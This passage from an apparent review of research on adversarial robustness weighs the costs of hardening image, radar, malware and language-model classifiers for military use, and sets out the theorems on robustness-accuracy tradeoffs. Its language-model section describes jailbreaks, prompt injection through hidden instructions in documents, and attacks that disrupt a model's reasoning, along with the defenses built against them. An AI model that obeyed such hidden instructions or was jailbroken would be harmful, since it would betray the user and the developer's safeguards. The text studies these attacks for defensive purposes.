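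Attacks on aerial detectors are also better established than attacks on radar, because researchers have printed adversarial patches and photographed the results. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. The strips worked better on a computer, where they cut the detector's score for the car by up to 86 percent. Outdoors, the roof patch, a sheet of about 119 by 84 centimeters, was more effective because it stayed visible. A defender who tests only on a computer may therefore prepare for the wrong attack. Simulating weather while designing the patches did not necessarily improve them.

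Wang and colleagues avoid adversarial training because a camera site typically has only a few hundred labeled images, which they consider too few for it. During part of the training, their method blacks out everything except the vehicles and puts patches of random pixels on them. Later it mixes the original images back in, since a detector that has only seen black backgrounds might report anything that isn't black. Random patches add little computing because they require no search for the worst case.

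The resulting detector kept an average confidence above 0.90 on clean images, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under attack, its confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with other leading defenses, and tests with printed patches confirmed the gain. Unlike mAP, confidence in vehicles that are present isn't lowered by false alarms, so these results are hard to compare with the losses of 30 and 36 percent.

Blacking out the background also helped Shaya's radar classifier in unfamiliar scenes that involved no attack. If a model fails both in new places and under attack because it relies on things other than the vehicle, one remedy could reduce both kinds of failure. But the two studies used different sensors and tasks, and neither tested both effects on one model.

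### Malicious programs

A malware detector examines a program file and decides whether it is harmful. The attacker wants to change the file so that the detector passes it, but the program must still work. This rules out most of the kinds of changes that fool image models, since altering bytes at random would usually break the program. A limit on the number of changed bytes also makes little sense as a perturbation budget, because an attacker can add any amount of material that never runs.

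In 2018, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues adapted the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues to malware detection in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*. Their detector represented each Windows program as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the program calls a given system function. The attack could add features but not remove them, because removing a function might disable the malware.

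In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, published in 2023, Lucas, Pai and colleagues studied classifiers that read the raw bytes of whole files. Generating working variants of a program is slow, and they had to make it much faster before they could train on enough of them. Training on random variations gave no protection against the best attacks. Training on weaker versions of an attack that took less computing usually did help against the full version, and in the best case it cut the full version's success rate from 90 to 5 percent.

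That is a larger gain than most image models achieve, but the drawback in malware detection is more false alarms, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. In an invented example, a military network checks a million harmless files a day. If hardening raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, clean accuracy would barely change, but analysts would have 1,000 more files a day to review. A buyer should therefore compare how many unaltered malicious files the hardened and unhardened detectors catch when both are set to the same low false-alarm rate.

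Resistance to known attacks may not last either. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues inserted pieces of harmless apps into malicious Android apps. The altered apps evaded both a leading detector and a hardened version of it.

### Language models

Language models have no single measure equivalent to clean accuracy. Developers look at a model's scores on ordinary tasks, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how much delay and computing a defense adds to each answer. Wrongful refusals could matter more to a military than to the public, because its analysts may need text that public filters are designed to block, such as a summary of a captured explosives manual.

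Attacks on language models come in two main forms. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce material its developer trained it to withhold. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. For armed forces, prompt injection is closer to the painted truck, because an enemy controls what the model sees and the user is on the defender's side.

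Google DeepMind has used adversarial training to defend its Gemini model against prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, published in May 2025, describes how automated attackers generated hidden instructions and the company trained Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's task. Google said this made the model more resistant without significantly affecting its performance on normal tasks. However, Google was judging its own product, and the model was still vulnerable to some attacks.

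Anthropic left its model unchanged and added separate classifiers, one to check what users send and one to check what the model writes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues presented the system in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers*. An early version withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts to find a jailbreak that would work on most forbidden questions, but it refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing to run. In automated tests, an improved version cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 percent. It raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7 percent. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration, several people got through all eight levels within a week.

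*Constitutional Classifiers++* described a second version in January 2026. A classifier that needs little computing screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. According to Anthropic, this system needed 40 times less computing than a single large classifier that reads every exchange, and refused 0.05 percent of requests in ordinary use. The overhead thus fell a long way in one year. It is so low partly because the classifiers guard against a narrow range of content, chiefly on weapons of mass destruction, which few users ask about. A military that wanted protection from every kind of hidden instruction would find it harder to define what to block.

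### More computing at answer time

The strongest evidence for complementarity comes from OpenAI. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and their answers generally improve with longer reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning also makes these models harder to attack. They attacked the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models with methods that included planted instructions and misleading examples. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and did not tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

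In many of the tests, the share of successful attacks fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer. A developer that adds reasoning only to get better answers would also get some robustness. The buyer in step five of the military argument wouldn't need to know they were buying robustness.

In the same paper, longer reasoning did not reliably help when the rules were ambiguous, because an attacker could phrase a request so that answering it seemed permissible. Some attacks also targeted the reasoning, getting a model to cut it short or waste it on something useless.

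In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues tested the finding on smaller, openly available models. Longer reasoning also made these models harder to attack when the attacker could not see the reasoning, but consistently made them easier to attack when the attacker could. The researchers add that hiding the reasoning is not a complete defence, since attackers may be able to extract it or reach it through the tools a model uses while reasoning.

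So the benefit is real, but it depends on conditions that an enemy will try to change. Users also wait longer for every answer, even when no one is attacking. An analyst can wait a minute for a report, but the classifier on the drone doesn't reason in text and must identify the truck before the truck is out of view.

Of these tasks, object detection shows the largest loss of clean performance from adversarial training, roughly a third. The loss appears small for radar classifiers, but the test was too easy to reveal much. Language model developers also report a small loss for their models. The figures above don't measure the loss for malware detectors.

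## Proofs that robustness and accuracy can conflict

The accuracy losses measured so far all come from particular training methods, so a better method might avoid them. A proof can rule that out for a given kind of data by showing that no classifier, however much training data and computing it uses, can be both as accurate as the best standard classifier and as robust as the best hardened one. Since 2018, researchers have proved this for several kinds of data, all of them mathematical constructions much simpler than photographs.

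### One strong clue and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data with two equally common classes. For the drone, let y = +1 stand for "military truck" and y = −1 for "something else". Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, or features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

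The strong feature, x₁, matches the class with probability p, for example 0.95. Each of the other, weak features is a random number with an average of η for trucks and −η for everything else, and a standard deviation of 1. Because η is small, one weak feature is nearly useless on its own. In an example with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature gives the right class only 51.2 percent of the time.

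Averaging the weak features cancels out most of their random variation. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so 0.03 is three standard deviations above zero, and the sign of the average gives the right class 99.9 percent of the time. The strong feature is right only 95 percent of the time, so a standard model will rely on the weak ones.

Suppose the truck's crew can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06. They lower each weak feature by that amount, which moves its average from η to −η, the average for "something else". The averaging classifier now gets only 0.1 percent of trucks right. The change is small compared with the ordinary variation in each weak feature, and far too small to reverse the strong feature, which would have to move by 1.

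The crew need to know how trucks differ from other objects on average but nothing about the classifier, so keeping the model secret would not help the defender here. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may be why attacks designed for one model often fool others.

### The theorem and its conditions

A cleverer classifier could not escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

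$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker who can change each feature by 2η or more.

The reason is that the attack makes members of one class look like members of the other. Take a truck whose strong feature is right and whose weak features the crew has reversed. Statistically, it is identical to an unaltered non-truck whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The more often a classifier gets such attacked trucks right, the more often it gets those non-trucks wrong. Let $e_{\text{right}}$ be its error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and $e_{\text{wrong}}$ its error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Then:

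$$\text{clean error} = p\,e_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,e_{\text{wrong}}$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le p\,e_{\text{wrong}} + (1-p)\,e_{\text{right}}$$

If the clean error is at most δ, then $e_{\text{wrong}}$ is at most δ/(1 − p). The limit on robust accuracy is highest when $e_{\text{wrong}}$ equals δ/(1 − p) and $e_{\text{right}}$ is zero, which gives the theorem.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) can have at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent clean accuracy can have at most 76 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95 percent on both measures.

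Lowering clean accuracy from 99 to 95 percent therefore raises the highest possible robust accuracy by 76 points. The theorem proves that robustness requires some loss of clean accuracy, but the loss is small in this example. Its size depends mainly on p, the probability that the strong feature is right. If p were only 70 percent, a classifier that relied on that feature would lose almost 30 points of clean accuracy.

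The conflict depends on several assumptions:

- The strong feature is right at least half the time but not always. With p = 1, a classifier would need nothing else.
- The weak features are numerous enough to beat the strong one. Averaging them gives more than 99 percent accuracy if η is at least 3/√d.
- The perturbation budget is at least 2η, so that the attacker can fully reverse the weak features, and less than 1, so that he cannot reverse the strong one.
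- No other feature survives the attack. A real truck has wheels, a cab and an outline, and a classifier that combined several such features might not need the weak ones.

The theorem holds even for a classifier built with exact knowledge of the data's distribution, so the conflict does not come from a shortage of training data. Adversarial training does not cause it either. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, under slightly stricter conditions, ordinary training of a common type of linear classifier leads to a clean accuracy above 99 percent and a robust accuracy below 1 percent. Adversarial training leads to the classifier that uses only the strong feature.

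They looked for the same mechanism in real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight to pixels barely related to the digit, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4 to 94.1 percent and raised robust accuracy from 13.7 to 76.1 percent. The paper's figures for new images must contain an error, because they put the adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy above its clean accuracy, which is impossible. Ordinary training on only the most informative pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did, which fits the theory.

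The results also depended on the amount of data, as the theory suggests. When Tsipras and colleagues trained neural networks on few images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, most clearly for handwritten digits. With more images, the gain shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

### Whether the weak patterns are real

The theorem matters little in practice unless photographs contain something like its weak features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that standard image collections are full of them. The paper calls them non-robust features, meaning patterns that predict the class well but that small changes can reverse and people can't make sense of. On this view, an attack fools a standard model by altering a learned pattern that really does go with the class, not because the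 model malfunctioned. For example, the fine texture of army paint might identify trucks reliably until a crew repaints one.

Their main experiment tested whether a network could learn from these patterns alone. The researchers altered each training image slightly until a standard model assigned it to a different class, then labeled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat", for example, though it still looked like a dog to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The new network classified them well, which it could not have learned to do if the alterations had been meaningless noise.

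*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of this training set. In one, the new labels were random, so only the non-robust features could help predict them. In the other, the visible contents were also related to the new labels, but in a misleading way. A network could have learned that dog shapes mean "cat" and then failed on ordinary photographs, but it still learned the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set containing only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a network with good robustness.

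The experiment is strong evidence that some alterations carry real information about the class, but not that all of them do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* points out that the theory does not address "adversarial bugs", alterations that exploit a blind spot in one particular network without using any feature of the data. Hardening lowers a model's accuracy if it makes the model stop using a real pattern, but it need not do so if it only removes a blind spot.

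*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are real. Researchers extract these features from networks trained on labeled images, so the features could partly reflect that kind of training. If so, training networks differently might avoid some of the loss in accuracy.

### Splitting the robust error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, describe the conflict through the position of a classifier's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to the other. They divide a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

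$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The robust error, $R_{\text{rob}}$, is 1 minus the robust accuracy, and the natural error, $R_{\text{nat}}$, is 1 minus the clean accuracy. The boundary error, $R_{\text{bdy}}$, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right when unaltered but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

This equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't prove a conflict. A conflict arises when reducing one part increases the other, and Zhang and colleagues give an example. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two classes alternate in stripes exactly as wide as the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.1, there are ten stripes. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has a natural error of zero, but an attacker can push any input into a neighboring stripe, so its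 robust error is 100 percent. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary to cross, so its natural and robust errors are equal, at 50 percent.

The example works because the budget is larger than the distance between the classes. This is a strong assumption, since it means an allowed change can move an input into the next stripe, where its true class is different. The stripe-following classifier labels the altered input correctly, and the researchers count this as an error only because they keep the original label. With photographs, the budget would have to be large enough to turn a truck into a bus. A defender could avoid this kind of conflict by choosing a smaller budget.

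The equation also led to a training method called TRADES, which minimizes the sum of two losses:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{X'}\,\phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

f(X) is the model's score for image X. The score's sign gives the model's answer, and its size gives the model's confidence. The loss φ is large when the number inside it is negative. The first term is ordinary training, which rewards agreement between the score and the correct label Y. The second term penalizes any difference between the model's answers for the original image and the worst altered version, X′, whether or not the original answer was correct. The min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues compares only the answer for the altered image with the correct label.

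The weight λ controls the balance. As λ grows, the second term becomes nearly constant and stops affecting the result, so training in the example produces the classifier that follows the stripes. As λ approaches zero, any difference between the two answers is penalized very heavily, and training produces the classifier that always gives the same answer. A developer can therefore train several models with different values of λ and choose among them.

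Zhang and colleagues proved that their two losses together set an upper limit on the robust error for any data, and that no tighter limit of this kind holds for all data. The proof assumes that minimizing the loss produces the most accurate classifier, which is true of most common losses. In their experiments, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57 percent, while a group of earlier defenses reached at most about 47 percent. TRADES therefore improved the tradeoff, but a developer who wants more of one kind of accuracy still has to accept less of the other.

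Mixing unaltered images into adversarial training is a simpler way to adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy. In an experiment by Tsipras and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, training on half unaltered and half attacked images gave 84.7 percent clean accuracy and 37.6 percent robust accuracy. Training on attacked images alone gave 79.6 and 41.9 percent.

### When one class is rare

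A drone probably sees far more other objects than military trucks. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved that such an imbalance can cause a conflict by itself. In their data, each class is a round cloud of points with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, centered on μ for one class and −μ for the other. The attacker can move a point by a distance ε, which is less than the length of μ. The best standard classifier and the best robust classifier both divide the clouds with a straight boundary, but in different places. They assign an input x to the first class in these cases:

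$$\text{standard: } x\cdot\mu > \frac{q}{2} \qquad\quad \text{robust: } x\cdot\mu > \frac{q}{2\,(1-\varepsilon/\lVert\mu\rVert)} \qquad\quad q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Here π is the first class's share of the inputs. When the classes are equally common, q is zero, the two boundaries coincide, and robustness doesn't reduce accuracy. Otherwise the best standard boundary lies nearer the center of the rarer class, and the best robust boundary lies farther in that direction.

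In the paper's example, μ has a length of 1, ε is 0.5 and the rare class makes up 20 percent of the inputs. Working through the formulas with these values gives the following accuracies:

| Inputs | Best standard classifier (% correct) | Best robust classifier (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| All, clean | 88.8 | 86.3 |
| All, attacked | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| Rare class, clean | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Rare class, attacked | 42.3 | 18.8 |
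| Common class, clean | 95.5 | 99.1 |
| Common class, attacked | 88.4 | 97.0 |

The robust classifier is more accurate under attack overall because it does better on the common class, but it does worse on the rare one. If the rare class is trucks, it finds only 35 percent of unaltered trucks instead of 62 percent, and it also finds fewer trucks under attack. A force that chose it for its higher robust accuracy would therefore miss more trucks, including those whose crews had altered them to fool the classifier.

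This result depends on counting all errors equally. If the force treated a missed truck as four times as bad as a false alarm, the two classes would carry equal weight, and a boundary halfway between them would be best with or without an attack. A buyer should therefore decide how much each kind of error matters before comparing models on robust accuracy.

With three classes, the most robust classifier may ignore one entirely. In an example from Dobriban and colleagues, the classes form three clusters in a row, with 30 percent of the inputs in the middle one. A classifier that never chooses the middle class has a lower robust error than the most accurate standard classifier.

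Besides the imbalance, the two-class proof assumes that the clouds are Gaussian and equally wide in all directions. Such clouds always overlap, so even the best classifier makes some errors without an attack. The result holds for any type of classifier and any amount of training data or computing. Even a deep network, which can draw a much more complicated boundary, cannot improve on the straight one, because among regions that contain a given share of a Gaussian cloud, one with a straight edge leaves the fewest additional points within an attacker's reach.

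### When some features are noisier than others

Robustness and accuracy can conflict even when the classes are equally common, if the clouds of data points are wider in some directions than in others. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves this for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network's input contains labeled examples from a new classification task and one more item to classify, which an attacker may have altered.

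When the features vary independently, the best classifiers give feature i these weights:

$$\text{standard: } \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i} \qquad\quad \text{robust: } \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

In these formulas, $\mu_i$ is the feature's average for the first class, $\lambda_i$ is its variance (the square of its standard deviation), and τ is a number that grows with the budget. A standard classifier gives a lot of weight to a feature that varies little, even if the classes differ only slightly on it. A robust classifier gives it much less, because an attacker can easily reverse a small difference.

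An invented example with two features shows how large the effect can be. The first feature averages 1 for trucks and −1 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.2 for trucks and −0.2 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best standard classifier gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first and is 98.7 percent accurate on clean inputs. If an attacker can move an input by a total distance of 0.54, its accuracy falls to 0.5 percent. The best robust classifier against this attack (τ = 1) gives the second feature less than half the weight of the first, and is 86.0 percent accurate on clean inputs and 69.2 percent accurate on attacked inputs.

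If both features had the same variance, adding τ would shrink both weights in the same proportion, so the classifier would give the same answers and lose no accuracy. Robustness reduces accuracy only when the features that distinguish the classes have at least two different variances. Kumano proved that the loss then persists even with unlimited training tasks and examples.

The proof also assumes that the budget is too small to cancel the difference between the classes, that the network has enough layers, and that all tasks have the same underlying averages and variances. Kumano used AI tools for parts of the proofs but reports checking all of them. The step that produces the accuracy loss is short and easy to verify from the weights.

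Kumano also tested ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class photograph tasks, using classes the networks had not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4 to 67.0 percent and raised robust accuracy from 27.6 to 52.8 percent. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8 to 62.4 percent. Clean accuracy fell from 78.0 to 74.6 percent, but results typically varied by about that much between runs.

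### A limit for any data

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proved a trade-off without assuming a particular data distribution. For any classifier, the clean error and the robust error add up to at least the share of inputs on which an alteration within the budget can change the classifier's answer. If that share is 30 percent, a classifier with a clean error of 2 percent has a robust error of at least 28 percent. The sum is also at least the probability that two labels for the same input would differ, which matters when the labels are uncertain.

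If every highly accurate classifier for some data has many inputs near its decision boundary, a robust classifier for that data must be less accurate. Applying this result means checking that condition for the data in question. The theorem itself requires only that the loss satisfy a mild inequality, which the usual losses do.

Bahmani derives a similar limit for regression, which means predicting a quantity, such as the distance to a vehicle. Suppose the quantity is a weighted sum of independent inputs of equal variance, plus noise that no model can predict. Robustness then costs accuracy once the attacker can move the inputs by much more than

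$$\frac{\sigma}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. The less noise there is, the more accurate the best model, but also the smaller the alteration it can tolerate without losing that accuracy. If the attacker can change every input slightly, the limit on each change also shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With four times as many inputs and the same ratio of signal to noise, the tolerable change is half as large. A sharper camera could therefore make the problem worse, although neighboring pixels in a real image are far from independent.

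### What the proofs leave open

These theorems prove that, for some data, no training method can avoid a loss of accuracy. They also show that the conflict can disappear after modest changes to the data, such as making the classes equally common and the features equally noisy. Bahmani warns against generalizing from simple models and cites Javanmard and Mehrabi's case in which a few underlying factors determine a very large number of inputs. If those factors are strong enough relative to the budget, the most accurate classifier is also nearly robust. Photographs of trucks might be like this, since vehicle type, viewing angle and lighting largely determine each pixel.

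Human vision suggests that accuracy and robustness are compatible, because faint noise rarely makes a person mistake a truck for something else. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people do worse than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore the brittle patterns that models use. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, today's models may still depend on these patterns and lose accuracy when hardening removes that dependence.

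Researchers would therefore have to measure whether real images force a conflict between robustness and accuracy. That depends on whether the classes lie farther apart than the perturbation budget, as some argue they do, and whether robust features are enough to tell them apart. Even a favorable answer would show only that a suitable classifier exists. A military buyer would also need someone able to train it and a computer on the drone powerful enough to run it.

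## Whether the conflict is inherent or a fault of present methods

The proofs use constructed data in which the two classes overlap or lie so close together that an attacker can make a member of one look like a member of the other. If the classes in real photographs lie farther apart, the proofs don't apply, and the lost accuracy must have another cause.

### How far apart the classes lie

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image in four collections to the nearest training image of a different class. They defined distance as the largest difference between two images in any single brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the same quantity a per-pixel budget limits.

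| Images | Usual budget | Smallest distance between two training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some of the classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row, the distance is more than twice the budget.

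Yang and colleagues proved that this is enough for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. Their classifier g measures how far an input x lies from the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class:

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\,X_i)}{r}, \qquad g(x)=\arg\min_i f_i(x)$$

Here $X_i$ is the set of all images of class i, and any two classes are at least 2r apart. An unaltered photograph of a truck is at distance 0 from the trucks and at least 2r from every other class. An alteration smaller than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the altered image is still less than r from the trucks and more than r from every other class. The classifier therefore labels it correctly, and it makes no errors on unaltered images either.

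On this view, the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is correct but doesn't describe photographs, because the classes in its data overlap.

The proof covers only pixel changes of up to half the distance between classes, or about 27/255 for CIFAR-10. Repainting a truck changes many pixels by more than that, so the proof doesn't cover it. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem also concerns every image that could occur, while the measurements cover only the images in the collections.

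Separation is also a weak condition, because any collection without near-duplicates satisfies it, whatever its labels. If someone shuffled the labels of such a collection at random, the theorem would still imply that an accurate and robust classifier exists for the shuffled labels, although nobody could learn it from examples.

### From existence to learning

Nobody can build the classifier in the proof, because it needs every possible photograph of a truck. A real network has to learn the boundary between trucks and everything else from a limited number of examples. In experiments by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network got 99.8 percent of its training images right when they were clean and about 93 percent when they were attacked. That accuracy didn't carry over to new images, of which it got 83.5 percent right when they were clean and 43.5 percent when they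 were attacked.

On handwritten digits, adversarial training gave a small network 99.3 percent clean accuracy and 97.2 percent robust accuracy, while ordinary training gave 99.2 and 59.8 percent. So adversarial training doesn't always reduce clean accuracy, even on real images.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, is a common way to make networks do better on new images. On SVHN, adding it to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 percent and robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 percent. A standard network with dropout reached 96.7 percent clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised clean accuracy by less than a point, and a gap of more than 7 points remained.

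Separated classes don't guarantee that learning is easy, as Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, proved for classifiers with a flat boundary. Chaudhuri is also an author of the paper by Yang and colleagues. Let d be the number of values in an input and n the number of training examples. When the classes are only just far enough apart for the budget, any learning method will, on some data, have a robust error of at least a constant times

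$$\frac{d}{n}$$

With n training examples and d input values, a standard method's clean error on the same data is at most a constant times 1/n, however large d is. A standard boundary can lie anywhere between the classes, but a robust one must stay far enough from both, so the method has to learn where their edges are. Only examples near an edge provide that information. Learning a robust boundary may therefore take four times as many examples when there are four times as many input values.

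The extra demand disappears when the classes are much farther apart than the budget requires, provided a flat boundary fits between them with room to spare. The distances in the table suggest that photographs meet the first condition, but they don't meet the second, because no flat boundary based on pixel values separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs.

### Too few examples

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem in which only a shortage of data can cause the loss of accuracy. The task is to predict a number y from a number x, and the right answer is x rounded to the nearest whole number, so a graph of the answers looks like a staircase. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and an attacker can shift them by less than 0.5, which never changes the right answer.

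Given a few examples, standard training draws a straight line through them. The line is right at every whole number, including those missing from the training data. Adversarial training also requires the answer to stay the same just to the left and right of each example. Suppose the examples include 3 and 7 but nothing in between. The curve must be flat around 3, climb, and be flat again around 7, so it will be too low at 4 and too high at 6. Adversarial training gave larger errors on ordinary inputs than standard training with 40 examples, but smaller errors with 25,000, when the examples covered every step.

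In a follow-up, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that even one additional, correctly labeled example can make a model worse. The following numbers are invented, but the reasoning is theirs. Suppose that y depends on the first of two inputs, $x_1$, and not at all on the second, $x_2$. The original training data say nothing about either, and the method chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, so both weights are 0. Now add the example $x_1=1$, $x_2=1$, $y=1$. The smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½. The first is closer to the truth, which is 1, but the second is now wrong. If $x_2$ has ten times the variance of $x_1$, the average squared error rises from 1 to

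$$1\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 + 10\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 = 2.75$$

If this is what happens in practice, more data should help, even without labels. In 2019, several groups proposed a method called robust self-training. It trains a standard model on the labeled images, uses that model to label many unlabeled ones, and then trains a second model adversarially on both sets. For problems like the one above, with no noise and unlimited unlabeled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the second model is at least as accurate as the standard one on clean inputs and that attacks do not lower its accuracy.

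They also tried the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabeled photographs, the network WideResNet-28-10 and a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Unlabeled images used | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
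| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The unlabeled images raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy by 4.5 points and its robust accuracy by 12.7. The gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6 when both networks had the images. It is 3.4 points if the standard network is trained without them. The robust accuracies come from a 20-step attack and would probably be lower under AutoAttack.

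With smaller budgets, robust self-training gave higher clean accuracy than standard training without the extra images. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the picture, even plain adversarial training did not lower clean accuracy, which was 95.0 percent, compared with 94.6 percent for the standard network.

When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on smaller portions of CIFAR-10, the gap grew, and they extrapolated that it should vanish with enough data. They cite a study by Min and colleagues in which the gap on constructed data first widens and then narrows as examples are added. On ImageNet, which has over a million labeled training images, the gap between matched models is still 8.5 points, though the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests differ in more than the amount of data.

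### Models that are too simple

A robust classifier may exist but be more complicated than the models people train. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proved that this can happen. In his first example, each of many features is +1 or −1 and matches the class 51 percent of the time. The sign of the sum of 40,000 features almost always matches the class. An attacker who can move every feature by ½ easily reverses the sign of the total, because the features average only 0.02 in the right direction. Every classifier that only adds up weighted features is vulnerable to this attack. But a classifier that first rounds each feature back to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and loses no accuracy.

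Rounding is easy, so Nakkiran constructed a second example in which robustness is extremely hard. One faint feature reveals the answer. The other features also determine it, but only through a calculation whose running time grows exponentially with their number. A standard classifier uses the faint feature and is always right. If an attacker erases that feature, any classifier has to do the calculation, and one without enough time can do little better than guess. Nakkiran considers a calculation this hard unlikely to occur in nature, but suggests that robust classification might still be too hard for networks of a given size.

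Raghunathan and colleagues object that their network was not too simple, because after adversarial training it classified 100 percent of its attacked training images correctly. That shows only that the network could handle those images, and handling all images may take a larger network.

Enlarging the network helps. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report that, with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, moving from ResNet-18 to the larger WideResNet-28-10 raised clean accuracy from 82.9 to 87.5 percent and robust accuracy from 46.7 to 51.0 percent. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.6 to 60.0 percent. Larger networks are usually more accurate with ordinary training too, so the gap between adversarially trained and standard models shrinks by less than these figures suggest.

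Size alone may not be enough, because training may fail to find a robust classifier that exists. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment with constructed data in which a classifier had to combine simple and complex features to be fully robust. Networks normally relied on the simple features alone. When attackers could change inputs enough to defeat those features, adversarially trained networks still didn't learn to use the complex ones. Their accuracy was 50 percent on both clean and attacked inputs, no better than guessing.

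### Too much margin, or the wrong target

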